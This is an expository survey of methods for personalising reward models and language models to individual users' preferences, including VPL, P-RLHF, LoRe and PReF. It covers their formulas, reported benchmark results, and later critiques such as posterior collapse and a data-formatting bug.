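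Acting on the inferred tastes was harder. In a simulated kitchen where each user wanted one of two jobs done, robots trained with the anonymous version succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 27% for the shared reward model. A version of P3L that was given the identity of the user behind each choice reached 83%. With four possible jobs, the success rate fell to 5% for the anonymous version and 66% for the version with identities.

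## VPL: a hidden user vector inferred from a few comparisons

Variational Preference Learning (VPL) describes each user by a vector of numbers, whereas EM-DPO sorts users into a few types. A network estimates this vector from a handful of the user's comparisons in one pass, so a new user requires no further training. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) tested VPL on simulated robots and on reward models for language in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*.

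### An average over every possible user

VPL gives the reward model a hidden vector $z$ as an extra input, so that a response's score is $r_z(x,y)$. Training should again make the recorded choices as probable as possible, but the data do not include $z$, so the probability of one user's choices is an average over every vector that the user might have:

$$p(c_1,\dots,c_n)=\int p(z)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(c_i\mid z)\,dz.$$

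With three types of user, this integral would be a sum of three terms. In VPL's experiments with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, $z$ has 512 coordinates. The scores come from a neural network, so the integral has no formula, and trying just ten values per coordinate would take $10^{512}$ evaluations. The exact posterior is also impractical to compute, because Bayes' rule divides by this integral.

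The calculation is easy with a single coordinate. Let $z$ be a user's taste for detail, normally distributed across users with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let a detailed answer score $z$ higher than a brief one. After a user picks the detailed answer once, the posterior for $z$ has a mean of 0.41 and a standard deviation of 0.91. The chance that the same user picks the detailed answer next time rises from 50% to 59%. VPL has to approximate this kind of update in hundreds of dimensions.

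### The encoder and the reward model

VPL trains an encoder network to map a user's comparisons $C$ directly to an approximate posterior, $q(z \mid C)$. This approximation is a normal distribution with a separate mean and standard deviation for each coordinate of $z$. The method is called *variational inference*, and it replaces a posterior that can't be computed with the best fit from a simpler family of distributions.

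1. A language model converts each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text.
2. For each comparison, a small network combines the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses.
3. An attention layer pools the user's comparisons, giving some more weight than others, and the encoder outputs the means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$.
4. The system draws a vector $z$ from that distribution.
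5. The reward model takes $z$ and the embedding of a new response, and returns a score.

The encoder and the reward model train together. For each user, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid C)}\Big[\sum_i \log P(c_i\mid z)\Big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid C)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The expectation measures how well vectors drawn from the encoder's distribution predict the user's choices. Training on this term fits the reward model in the ordinary way, but also teaches the encoder to put into $z$ whatever helps predict those choices.

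The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior. If the prior is standard normal, it equals

$$\tfrac12\sum_j\big(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\log\sigma_j^2\big).$$

This is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1, which makes the encoder's output the same as the prior. It grows as the means move away from zero or the standard deviations shrink below 1, so an unusual or very precise estimate must improve the predictions enough to outweigh its penalty. The weight $\beta$ scales the penalty. At $\beta=1$, the objective never exceeds the logarithm of the integral above and equals it when $q$ is the exact posterior, so the objective is a sensible substitute for that logarithm.

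In the main language experiments, the encoder reads up to eight comparisons and the reward model must predict another of that user's choices. Poddar and colleagues found that the encoder learned well on larger datasets only if they repeated each training choice four or eight times, each time with a different sample of the user's other comparisons.

However, their settings for the largest language dataset list $\beta$ as 0.0, which removes the KL term. Without it, the standard deviations can shrink towards zero, so they no longer measure how uncertain the system should be about a user.

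### P-RLHF: one stored vector per known user

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) learns user vectors without an encoder. Its method, P-RLHF, keeps a table with one embedding for each user in the training data. In the simplest version, each embedding is the sum of a generic part shared by all users and a personal offset. Training adjusts the table and the language model together. The embedding goes in front of the prompt as ten artificial tokens (tokens are the units of text a model reads), so P-RLHF changes what the model writes, whereas VPL's reward model only scores responses.

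The training loss is the DPO loss computed twice for each comparison, once with the user's own embedding and once with the generic one. At deployment, the model uses the generic embedding for anyone missing from the table, plus any written self-description they have supplied.

Li's team tested this on ten annotators, relabelling their choices so that seven always preferred the longer of two summaries and three always preferred the shorter. P-RLHF predicted these annotators' choices with 91% accuracy, against 59% for ordinary DPO. For annotators not in the table, both methods scored 55%. To do better, P-RLHF would have to learn an offset for each of those people, while VPL would only need to run their comparisons through the encoder.

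The trained model wrote nothing for the three annotators who preferred shorter summaries. Li and colleagues count this as ideal behaviour, because an empty response scores highest for someone who always picks the shorter option. But a person who picks the shorter of two summaries presumably still wants a summary. The training data contained no empty responses, so the model had extrapolated far beyond anything a user had chosen.

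P-RLHF also did surprisingly well against a model that had the user's real preference in its prompt. On six simulated users, GPT-4 rated P-RLHF's response as the better one 70% of the time. The prompted model is not an upper limit on performance, because it had only an instruction to follow, while P-RLHF had trained on responses each user liked.

### Shifts and scales of reward

Choices reveal only differences between scores, which causes trouble when one system has to serve many users. Poddar and colleagues illustrate this with two reward functions that explain a choice of A over B equally well. One gives A and B rewards of 100 and 50, and the other gives them 50 and 0. They use this example to make a point about the scale of rewards, but it shows a shift, because A's reward is 50 higher than B's in both cases. A change of scale would turn 100 and 50 into, say, 10 and 5. The difference would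 then be only 5, and the Bradley–Terry model would assign a different probability to choosing A.

The difference is tiny, though, because a lead of 5 already gives A a 99.3% chance of winning. If a simulated user always makes the same choice, a larger lead always fits the data slightly better, so the lead's final size depends more on training details than on how much the user cares. One user's rewards can end up ten times as large as another's, and a policy (the system that acts on the rewards) trained for both will mostly serve the user with the larger rewards.

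VPL's fix is to replace each reward with a preference probability. The new reward of an outcome $s$ is the average chance that this user prefers it to other outcomes in the data:

$$\bar r_z(s)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\sigma\big(r_z(s)-r_z(s')\big)\big].$$

This is the Borda count again, calculated for one user at a time. It lies between 0 and 1, and adding a constant to all the original rewards doesn't change it. Three outcomes with rewards of 0, 5 and 10 get new rewards of about 0.003, 0.5 and 0.997. Multiplying the original rewards by ten changes these only to 0, 0.5 and 1. Weak preferences remain weak, since small differences in reward give probabilities near one half.

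The fix improved the success rate of VPL's policies in simulated navigation. Poddar's team did not train a policy for language tasks and did not test the fix on them.

### Choosing informative comparisons

A comparison is informative if different kinds of user would answer it differently. One of VPL's test datasets, *Pets*, contains two types of user and descriptions of four animals. Both types like birds best and rabbits least, but one prefers dogs to cats and the other cats to dogs, so only a comparison between dogs and cats reveals a user's type.

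Mutual information is the general measure of how much, on average, the answers reduce uncertainty about $z$. In the brief-or-detailed population, the uncertainty about a new user's type is 0.97 bits. One comparison removes only 0.27 bits, because a fifth of users pick the kind of answer they like less.

VPL draws many candidate sets of two to eight comparisons. For each set, it runs the encoder on every possible pattern of answers (4 for two comparisons, 256 for eight) and keeps the set that narrows the posterior most on average. To simplify the calculation, it treats all patterns as equally likely, although some never occur in *Pets*, where no user prefers rabbits to birds. The search happens once, after training, so every new user gets the same questions regardless of their earlier answers.

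In simulated control tasks, policies reached the same performance with half as many questions as when the questions were chosen at random. Poddar and colleagues suggest that the technique could transfer to language models but did not test this.

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) later tested a related idea on language, using survey answers instead of comparisons between responses. Its encoder builds on VPL's and infers a 32-number vector of a person's values. After each answer, the system updates the posterior and picks the question expected to reveal most about the person's answers to *other* questions. It stops when the best remaining question is expected to reveal much less than the first one was.

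The main test used American and British respondents to the World Values Survey. A frozen language model (one whose weights do not change), steered by the inferred vector, had to predict each person's answers to questions it had not seen them answer. With answers to about 8 of the 131 available questions, it achieved 94% of the accuracy gain it got from a person's full set of answers. A standard adaptive questionnaire, which places everyone on a single scale, stopped after about 7 questions with 31% of the gain.

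Results were less dramatic on other datasets. On PrimeX, a survey of opinions and beliefs about the world, VISTA stopped after a quarter of the questions, having achieved 62.5% of the gain, and the standard method did about as well with slightly more questions. All these tests involve choosing between fixed answers. Xu and colleagues do not establish which questions would be most useful for free writing.

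### How VPL did on constructed users

For the main language tests, Poddar and colleagues simulated users with UltraFeedback, a public collection of 64,000 pairs of responses with separate scores for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Each simulated user always prefers the response with the higher score on one particular attribute. The dataset with two types of user uses helpfulness and honesty, and the dataset with four types uses all four attributes.

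| Language model behind the reward model | Types of user | Ordinary reward model | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Two | 49.84% | 74.75% |
| GPT-2 | Four | 53.48% | 61.49% |
| Llama 2 7B | Two | 47.17% | 76.41% |

The figures measure how often each reward model gave the higher score to the response the user preferred. The GPT-2 results are averages of three training runs, and the Llama 2 results come from one run.

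The two-type dataset leaves out every pair on which the types agreed or either was indifferent. On the remaining pairs, about 4,000 or 6% of the original collection, the two types make opposite choices, so a reward model that does not know the user cannot do better than chance. The ordinary model performed at chance, and VPL beat it by 25 points. If the two models did equally well on the excluded pairs, VPL's lead over the whole collection would be about 1.6 points.

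The filtering also makes these users very easy to identify. They never make mistakes, and the types disagree on every question, so one answer is enough to determine a user's type. The encoder gets eight, all to questions from a fixed pool of 100 (16 for Llama 2). VPL's remaining errors in the two-type test therefore probably come mostly from misjudging which response is more helpful or more honest, rather than from misidentifying the user's type.

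The four-type test is harder. It leaves out pairs on which all four types agreed, but two of the types may still agree on a given pair, and the encoder gets between two and eight answers.

Poddar's team did not report a true-profile baseline for these tests, but one of their side experiments gives an approximate one. They trained an ordinary reward model on only the honesty type's choices from the four-type dataset, and it reached 77.04%. If the other three types are about as predictable, VPL closed roughly a third of the gap between the ordinary model and one given the user's type.

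In a noise test, the researchers flipped some of the answers that the encoder read. VPL still beat the ordinary reward model with 25% of the answers flipped, and more answers made it more robust, as simple vote-counting would predict. If each answer is wrong a quarter of the time, a majority vote identifies one of two opposite types 75% of the time with two answers and 93% with eight. When half the answers were flipped, they carried no information, and VPL did no better than the ordinary model.

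All of these results measure how well a reward model ranks existing responses. No language model wrote anything for the constructed users, so the tests don't show whether VPL would lead to better personalised text.

### When the encoder ignores the user

Later work found that VPL can appear to train normally and still learn nothing about individual users. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained it with newer Llama 3 models on a much larger version of the constructed-user data. In many runs the encoder produced the same output for every user, a failure known as *posterior collapse*.

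Kim and Kim suggest two causes: noisy choices and long texts make it hard for the encoder to produce a useful $z$ early in training, and the reward model can already predict many choices from the prompt and responses alone. The reward model therefore learns to ignore $z$. Only the KL term then acts on the encoder, pushing every mean to 0 and every standard deviation to 1. Using $z$ would no longer improve the reward model's predictions, because $z$ contains no information about the user. Encoding that information would not improve them either while the reward model ignores $z$.

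They detect collapse by counting *active* coordinates, those whose mean varies noticeably between users. They also use a swap test, which exchanges the chosen and rejected responses in all of a user's comparisons to create an imaginary user with opposite tastes. A collapsed encoder gives both users the same distribution. With a working encoder, the means changed sign and the standard deviations stayed the same.

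Their remedy, SPL, adds a penalty that encourages this mirror pattern:

$$\tfrac12\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu_{\text{swap}})\big)+\tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell_{\text{swap}})\big),\qquad \ell=\log\sigma^2.$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones, and $\eta$ sets how much weight the variances get. The pattern would be exact if scores were linear in $z$, because $-z$ would then reverse every preference. SPL also changes how the reward model uses $z$ and passes $z$ through a normalising flow, a series of learned reversible transformations that turns the normal distribution into a more flexible one. The results with Llama-3.1-8B were as follows.

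| Method | Accuracy, two types | Active coordinates, two types | Accuracy, four types | Active coordinates, four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 62.59% | – | 57.40% | – |
| VPL | 62.66% | 91% | 57.14% | 0% |
| SPL | 63.71% | 97% | 62.21% | 96% |

These accuracies cannot be compared with VPL's original ones. The ordinary model scores well above chance on two types here, which would be impossible if the types disagreed on every pair.

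With four user types, VPL collapsed at all three KL weights that Kim and Kim tried, and its accuracy matched the ordinary model's. SPL's accuracy was about five points higher. With two types, VPL collapsed even at the smallest KL weight, so a heavy penalty cannot fully explain the collapse. When its encoder was active, VPL was still no more accurate than the ordinary model, so a vector that varies between users does not necessarily help to predict their choices.

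It is less clear which part of SPL is responsible for the improvement. On the 8B model with four types, the encoder still collapsed with the mirror penalty alone, while the other two changes reached 62.08% without it. On a smaller model, removing the penalty lowered the score by about three points. Xu and colleagues use the same penalty in VISTA.

Kalra and colleagues also report posterior collapse in VPL in two simulated control environments. But in their runs the encoder began to output invalid numbers, which is a different fault from ignoring the user.

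### Putting the vector into the generator

A system can use a personalised reward model to choose among finished responses. Several newer methods feed the inferred vector to the language model itself. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, do this with LatentPersonal, which learns from examples of responses suited to a user instead of comparisons. It builds on LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model cheaply. LoRA leaves each large weight matrix unchanged and adds a small update $BA$, in which $A$ compresses the input to a few numbers and $B$ expands them again. LatentPersonal places the user's vector between the two:

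$$\Delta W_u = B\,\mathrm{diag}(z_u)\,A.$$

Each coordinate of $z_u$ strengthens, weakens or reverses one direction of change. All users share the same $A$ and $B$, so adapting to a new person only requires the encoder to compute $z_u$, which takes about 0.02 seconds for one example. The training objective has the same form as VPL's but replaces the loss on choices with the loss on the user's other responses.

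LatentPersonal's advantage is largest when it has very little data. On HiCUPID, a benchmark of conversations with personal assistants, an unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 3.57 for personalised content. With one example per user, LatentPersonal scored 5.95, and training a separate LoRA update for each user scored 5.57. With eight examples, the two methods scored about the same, at 6.24 and 6.26. On the PRISM data, putting eight examples in the prompt worked slightly better than LatentPersonal.

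Some of the improvement over the unmodified model probably has little to do with individual users. Word overlap with the reference responses on HiCUPID rose from 0.16 to 0.42 with one example and stayed there with eight, which suggests that the shared weights had learned the dataset's general style. A swap experiment provides better evidence of personalisation, since performance fell when the model received another user's vector or the average one.

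Without the KL term, the one-example HiCUPID score fell to 4.57, lower than the 4.72 that Chen and colleagues obtained by removing the user vector. An unregularised vector was apparently worse than none, although VPL's best-known results came with the KL term switched off.

VISTA also has a version that writes free text, in which a small network turns the inferred vector into 16 artificial tokens. Xu and colleagues tested it on 23 simulated users, each with a taste for or against spicy and vegetarian food. It scored 4.4 points higher than a model given a sentence describing each user's true tastes, and it tied with a model that was also given the exact numbers. On real people's opinions in PrimeX, using the person's own vector instead of the average one improved accuracy by only 1.2 points. For people who held the majority view on a question, it reduced accuracy by 2.1 points.

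All of these encoders make one quick prediction, which may not be the best vector for the person. *Personality Latents* (Cho and Cheong, 2026) measured how much is lost by relying on that prediction. Its observed profile is a person's own writing. During training, gradient descent adjusts a separate vector for each person to make their posts as probable as possible under a frozen Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. At the same time, an encoder learns to predict these vectors from the posts. For someone new, the system can use the encoder's prediction unchanged or refine it with sixty steps of gradient descent on the person's posts, which takes about 30 seconds.

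This design can collapse in its own way if the model learns one generic writing style and ignores the vector. To prevent this, an extra loss penalises the model unless each person's vector explains their posts better than someone else's vector does, by a fixed margin.

The evaluation used 360 people who were not in the training data. The model answered questions using each person's vector, and a scorer trained on real human posts predicted the person's documented personality from the answers. Some prompts were neutral everyday situations, and others were interview questions designed to bring out a trait. The table gives a correlation for PANDORA and the AUC for the rest. The AUC is the chance that the scorer ranks a random person with a trait above a random person without it, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

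| Source of personality labels | Prompts | Predicted vector | Refined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBTI types from forum profiles | Neutral | 0.649 | 0.754 |
| | Interview | 0.729 | 0.782 |
| Essays, Big Five questionnaire | Neutral | 0.579 | 0.563 |
| | Interview | 0.573 | 0.588 |
| PANDORA, Big Five test scores | Neutral | 0.204 | 0.135 |
| | Interview | 0.143 | 0.164 |

With neutral prompts on the MBTI data, the predicted vector achieved 59% of the refined vector's lead over guessing. With interview questions, it achieved 81%. On the other two datasets, the signal was weak for every method, and refinement made the neutral-prompt results worse. Refinement only makes a person's posts more probable, and it can do that by capturing their favourite topics or turns of phrase. The comparison also measures only what the encoder misses in the posts, because traits that the posts never reveal are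 missing from both vectors.

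## LoRe and PReF: a user described by weights on shared reward functions

VPL's user vector can have hundreds of coordinates. LoRe and PReF, two methods from 2025, describe a user with a handful of weights instead. Both assume that people judge responses by the same few qualities and differ only in how much each quality matters to them. If $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$ are shared reward functions, each of which scores responses for one quality, then user $u$ gives a response the score

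$$r_u(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y).$$

Training fits the shared reward functions to many users' choices. For a new user, only the $K$ weights are unknown, so a few choices might be enough to personalise the score.

The idea comes from recommender systems. A film site can arrange its ratings in a table with a row for each user and a column for each film, then approximate the whole table by multiplying a small table of users' weights by a small table of films' qualities. A language model can write an unlimited number of responses, so LoRe and PReF replace the table of films' qualities with a network that computes the qualities of any text.

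### What one choice reveals about the weights

Suppose the three shared functions score brevity, warmth and evidence, and a user has weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Response A scores 1 point higher than response B on brevity, the same on warmth and 1 point lower on evidence. For this user, A leads by

$$0.7\times 1+0.2\times 0+0.1\times(-1)=0.6,$$

and the Bradley–Terry model gives A a probability of $\sigma(0.6)\approx 0.65$.

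A user with the opposite priorities, 0.1 for brevity and 0.7 for evidence, would still pick A 35% of the time. If both users were equally likely beforehand, a choice of A would raise the probability of the first user to only 65%. Reaching 95% would take about fifteen answers to questions of this kind, on average. Those answers wouldn't show how much the user values warmth, because A and B are equally warm.

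Fewer answers are needed when the two responses differ more. If they differed by 5 points on brevity and evidence instead of 1, the first user would pick A 95% of the time and the second 5% of the time, so one answer would be as informative as five consecutive answers to the original question.

### LoRe: learning the functions and weights together

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, start from a frozen reward model that converts each prompt and response into an embedding of 4,096 numbers. A matrix with $K$ rows turns the embedding into $K$ scores. Training adjusts this matrix and every user's weights at the same time to minimise

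$$\sum_{u}\frac{1}{n_u}\sum_{i=1}^{n_u}-\log\sigma\Big(w_u^{\top}\big(\phi(x_i,y_i^+)-\phi(x_i,y_i^-)\big)\Big),$$

where $n_u$ is the number of choices that user $u$ has made. Dividing by $n_u$ gives every user the same influence on the shared functions. The weights must be non-negative and sum to one. For a new user, LoRe keeps the functions fixed and minimises the same loss over that user's weights alone.

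The table shows the published accuracy on unseen choices by new users.

| Data | Choices per training user | Choices per new user | Generic reward model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 45 | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries | 100 | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| PRISM | about 4 | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

PersonalLLM's users are simulated. Ten existing reward models score each response, and each user's score is a weighted average of those ten. These users therefore satisfy LoRe's assumption exactly, and the result shows that LoRe can recover this structure where it exists. A system with the true weights and the ten original scores would predict every choice, so LoRe closed about half of the profile gap.

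The most impressive result, a ten-point gain on PRISM from only four choices per person, is unreliable. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found a formatting error in LoRe's released code. The code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected one as a list, which added brackets and quotation marks to the rejected responses. A reward model could therefore identify the chosen response by its punctuation. When they fixed the error, accuracy on unseen choices fell from about 98% to about 59%, the same as the pretrained reward model that LoRe builds on. They report that, according to correspondence with the LoRe team, the error had affected the published accuracies.

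### PReF: factorising the table of choices

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, make the link to recommender systems explicit. Their method, PReF, arranges the training data in a matrix with a row for each user and a column for each comparison. An entry is 1 if the user chose the first response and 0 if they chose the second. Behind each entry is a probability, and under the Bradley–Terry model the log-odds of these probabilities factorise:

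$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\Lambda^{\top}\Phi.$$

Each column of $\Lambda$ contains one user's weights, and each column of $\Phi$ contains the differences between two responses' scores on the $K$ shared functions. For the user in the example, the dot product of the weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the differences (1, 0, −1) is 0.6, which is the log-odds for the probability of 0.65.

The system receives only the 0s and 1s, and usually only some of them. PReF first treats them as rough probabilities and applies singular value decomposition, which finds the best approximation to a matrix with a given number of factors. This gives starting values for the weights and the functions. Training then adjusts both to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights. The starting values matter because PReF multiplies the weights by the functions, so training can settle on a poor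 combination. With random starting values, accuracy varied much more between training runs.

The factorisation works only if several people judge the same pair of responses. Real datasets rarely have this overlap, and PRISM has none, because participants wrote their own prompts. To create overlap, Shenfeld's team had language models play PRISM participants and supply 50 judgments per prompt.

### How PReF questions a new user

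For a new user, the functions are fixed and finding the weights is an ordinary logistic regression. PReF chooses each question according to the answers so far, whereas VPL gives everyone the same set. It keeps a matrix of what it has learned,

$$H=\sum_{s}\sigma'(\lambda^{\top}d_s)\,d_s d_s^{\top}+\beta I,$$

where $d_s$ holds the differences between the two responses in question $s$, $\lambda$ is the current estimate of the weights, $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function and $\beta$ sets the penalty on large weights. The uncertainty about a possible next question $d$ is $\sqrt{d^{\top}H^{-1}d}$, and PReF looks for the question that makes this largest.

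In the example, the first question compared brevity with evidence. The remaining uncertainty is greatest for pairs that differ in warmth, and for pairs in which one response is both briefer and better supported than the other. PReF would therefore use one of these kinds of pair for its next question. It can steer a language model to write such a pair, so it does not have to search for one. In a test on simulated users, fifteen questions chosen this way were as useful as more than forty random ones.

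Shenfeld's team built a dataset of 84 simulated users, each with two traits drawn from seven opposing pairs, such as a taste for concise or for verbose answers. After five answers from a new user, PReF scored 77% and VPL 78%. After twenty, PReF had risen to 85% while VPL had stopped at 80%. (The paper's text describes these figures as a measure of how well each method ranks responses, but the table's caption calls them win rates over unpersonalised responses.)

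On the extended PRISM data, PReF's responses beat unpersonalised ones 77% of the time after five choices, compared with 62% for responses from a model given the participant's own written instructions. These results don't show that five choices work better than a written description, because language models simulating the participants supplied PReF's training data and a language model also judged the responses. PReF may have learned the judging model's preferences better than the participants'.

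### The volunteers

PReF was also tested with 28 human volunteers, who each saw thirty prompts with two responses and picked one response each time. PReF inferred each volunteer's weights from the first fifteen choices. In the last fifteen, one response was the default answer from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and the other was that answer adapted to the volunteer's weights. The volunteers did not know that the task had two parts. They preferred the adapted response 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

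This is good evidence that people liked the adapted responses, but weaker evidence that the inferred weights were the reason. The study did not test responses adapted to the average volunteer or to someone else. If most volunteers wanted longer or more informal answers than GPT-4o's default, a single adaptation for everyone might have won nearly as often.

### Keeping uncertainty about the weights

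Lee and colleagues object that LoRe and PReF store only a single best estimate of each user's weights. Their method, Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), represents the user as a normal distribution, as VPL does. An encoder turns each past choice into a distribution, and VRF multiplies these together, so clear evidence counts for more and the combined distribution narrows as choices accumulate. Each shared reward function also has a distribution in the same space. VRF gives a function more weight the closer its distribution is to the user's in both position and spread.

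VRF also makes training predictions less confident when the shared functions disagree about a pair. If $\mu$ is the weighted average of their score differences and $s^2$ is the weighted variance, it replaces $\sigma(\mu)$ with

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right).$$

In the example, $\mu$ is 0.6 and $s^2$ is 0.44, so the probability of choosing A falls only from 65% to 64%. With differences of 5, 0 and −5, it falls from 95% to 79%.

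But $s^2$ measures disagreement between the functions, which can be large even when the system has accurately estimated a user's mixed priorities. A user whose true weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gets the same reduction after a thousand choices as after one. The user's distribution affects the score only through the weights, which end up as a single list, as in LoRe.

The change in training still seems to help. On PRISM, VRF predicted new users' choices with 61.6% accuracy, compared with 60.2% for a generic reward model and 59.7% for LoRe. When Lee's team restored the ordinary loss, average accuracy over training and new users fell from 61.8% to 58.2%, below the generic model. VRF's predicted probabilities on PRISM were also closer to actual frequencies, with an average gap of 2.7 percentage points, against 8.4 for the generic model. On Reddit summaries with 150 choices per training user, VRF's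 gap was slightly larger than the generic model's.

VRF's encoder also finds a new user's weights faster, in 0.6 milliseconds, excluding the time the language model takes to read the user's past choices. LoRe and PReF have to solve a small optimisation problem for each user, and methods of this kind took 83 to 114 milliseconds.

### What the shared functions mean

The data may not single out brevity, warmth and evidence as the shared functions. Suppose a system replaced brevity and warmth with two other functions, "brevity plus warmth" and "brevity minus warmth". The user with weights of 0.7 and 0.2 would now have weights of 0.45 and 0.25, and every response would get the same score as before. Eldagla and colleagues show that this holds for any reversible mixing of the functions if the weights can take any value. Choices can determine each user's overall score function, but they don't fix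 the meaning of a label on any single shared function.

Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, therefore studies quantities that mixing does not change. It splits each user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation:

$$w_u=\bar w+\delta_u.$$

The shared part defines one direction in the embedding space that describes what the population likes. To interpret it, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write pairs of responses that differed in a single concept, such as confidence or formatting, and compared each concept's direction with the population's. They used Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries. The population's direction matched seven of eleven concepts better than random directions did. Confidence, helpfulness, fluency, diversity and formatting still matched after the researchers removed what the direction shared with the pretrained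 reward model. Length was almost useless as a predictor in this dataset, although it was the strongest influence on scores in PRISM.

These matches are weak. The largest cosine was 0.08, where 1 would mean identical directions. The concept directions also changed when a different language model wrote the example pairs, and the two versions for repetition pointed partly in opposite directions. Even the population's direction differed when the researchers fitted it separately to two halves of the users. The two versions had a cosine of 0.37, although they predicted choices almost equally well. Shenfeld's team got clearer labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", when they asked GPT-4 to label PReF's main dimensions, but they had built their simulated users from such opposites.

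More importantly, the personal deviations did not help. On Community Alignment, the full model was 3 percentage points more accurate than the pretrained reward model, but setting every user's deviation to zero changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The same was true for people who had made more than 250 choices, so a shortage of data is not an obvious explanation. For new users, fitting a deviation from five choices lowered accuracy by 1.2 points compared with giving everyone the population's weights, and fitting one from fifty choices did not raise accuracy either. On PRISM, a person's own fitted direction predicted their choices no better than another user's.

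The method does find personal tastes when they are strong enough. When Eldagla's team added an artificial preference to the PRISM embeddings, with half the users for it and half against, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Real people's tastes may be weaker or depend on the topic, or these embeddings may not capture them.

### A user outside the shared functions

Both methods can only reweight the functions they already have, so they may fail some users, such as people who dislike what others like. LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, so it cannot represent opposite tastes with a single function. On simulated users with conflicting preferences, it scored 51% with one function, while Reward Basis Decomposition, which allows negative weights, scored 89%. LoRe caught up with two functions, since the second could be the reverse of the first. It needs an extra function for each quality that some people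 like and others dislike.

A taste that no reward function measures is harder to handle. Suppose a user of the system that scores brevity, warmth and evidence cares only about humour. If humour is unrelated to all three, PReF's penalty will pull the weights towards zero and the predictions towards 50–50, which fairly reflects the lack of information about this user's taste. LoRe's weights must sum to one, so unless its functions cancel out, it will assign the user tastes they do not have. If funny responses also tend to be warm, both methods will mistake the taste for humour for a taste for warmth. Further choices will increase their confidence in this error, and they will favour warm responses that are not funny.

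The remedy is to learn more functions, but a taste shared by few users barely affects the training loss, so it is likely to be among the last learned. Each extra function also adds a weight to estimate for every new user. On the extended PRISM data, with forty choices per user, PReF gained little from having more than six functions. A separate reward model for each person has no such limits, but it needed about 25 times as many answers to match PReF's accuracy. PReF's volunteers faced a similar problem to the person who likes humour, because their shared functions came from the seven invented pairs of traits and could not capture any other tastes they had.

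### Comparisons on the same data

Methods tend to do best in the papers that introduce them. On PersonalLLM's most diverse users, LoRe scored 6.9 points above the generic reward model in its own paper but 1.9 points below it in Lee's. PReF did worse than LoRe in Lee's test, scoring 81.1% for new users against the generic model's 90.5%, although it scored 94.4% for users in its training data.

Three studies have compared several methods on choices made by real people. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) used data from 131 people in Chatbot Arena and 723 in PRISM. The study kept comparisons on which five language-model judges disagreed, since these are more likely to depend on taste. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used Chatbot Arena and the Reddit summaries, and Lee's team used PRISM and the Reddit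 summaries.

The comparisons include two other methods, which *One Adapts to Any* (2026) describes briefly. PAL represents each user as a mixture of a few prototypes. GPO trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict a user's next choice from the embeddings of earlier ones. The table shows accuracy for new users. "Generic" means a reward model trained on all users' choices.

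| Study | Data | Generic | VPL | PAL | GPO | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Reddit summaries | 64.3% | 56.9% | 56.4% | 64.6% | 68.4% |
| Lee and colleagues | Reddit summaries | 59.0% | 57.5% | 59.1% | – | 61.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | 78.1% | 61.9% | 58.4% | 77.7% | 78.4% |
| Ryan and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | 68.3% | 54.9% | 56.7% | 56.7% | – |
| Lee and colleagues | PRISM | 60.2% | 58.8% | 60.8% | – | 59.7% |
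| Ryan and colleagues | PRISM | 64.3% | 58.2% | 54.2% | 56.5% | – |

VPL scores below the generic model in every row, but some of these comparisons were uneven. Xu's team ran VPL and PAL on the small, old language models specified in those methods' released code, while the other methods used embeddings from a much larger model. In Ryan's study, the generic model could also train on data from people who had made too few choices for the personalised methods to use.

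The best personalised methods beat the generic model by small amounts. The gain is two to six points on the Reddit summaries, where about forty annotators each labelled thousands of pairs, far more than an ordinary user would provide. The largest gain is 2.9 points on Chatbot Arena and 1.4 on PRISM.

PerSPL, which Xu's team introduced, has the largest gains on the Reddit summaries and Chatbot Arena. It fits LoRe-style weights, applies each user's reward model to a large pool of unlabelled responses, and then retrains on the confident predictions. Retraining could improve the shared functions as well as the personal weights, and the main comparison doesn't separate the two effects. The distinction matters because Reward Basis Decomposition's entire 3-point gain on Community Alignment came from its shared part.

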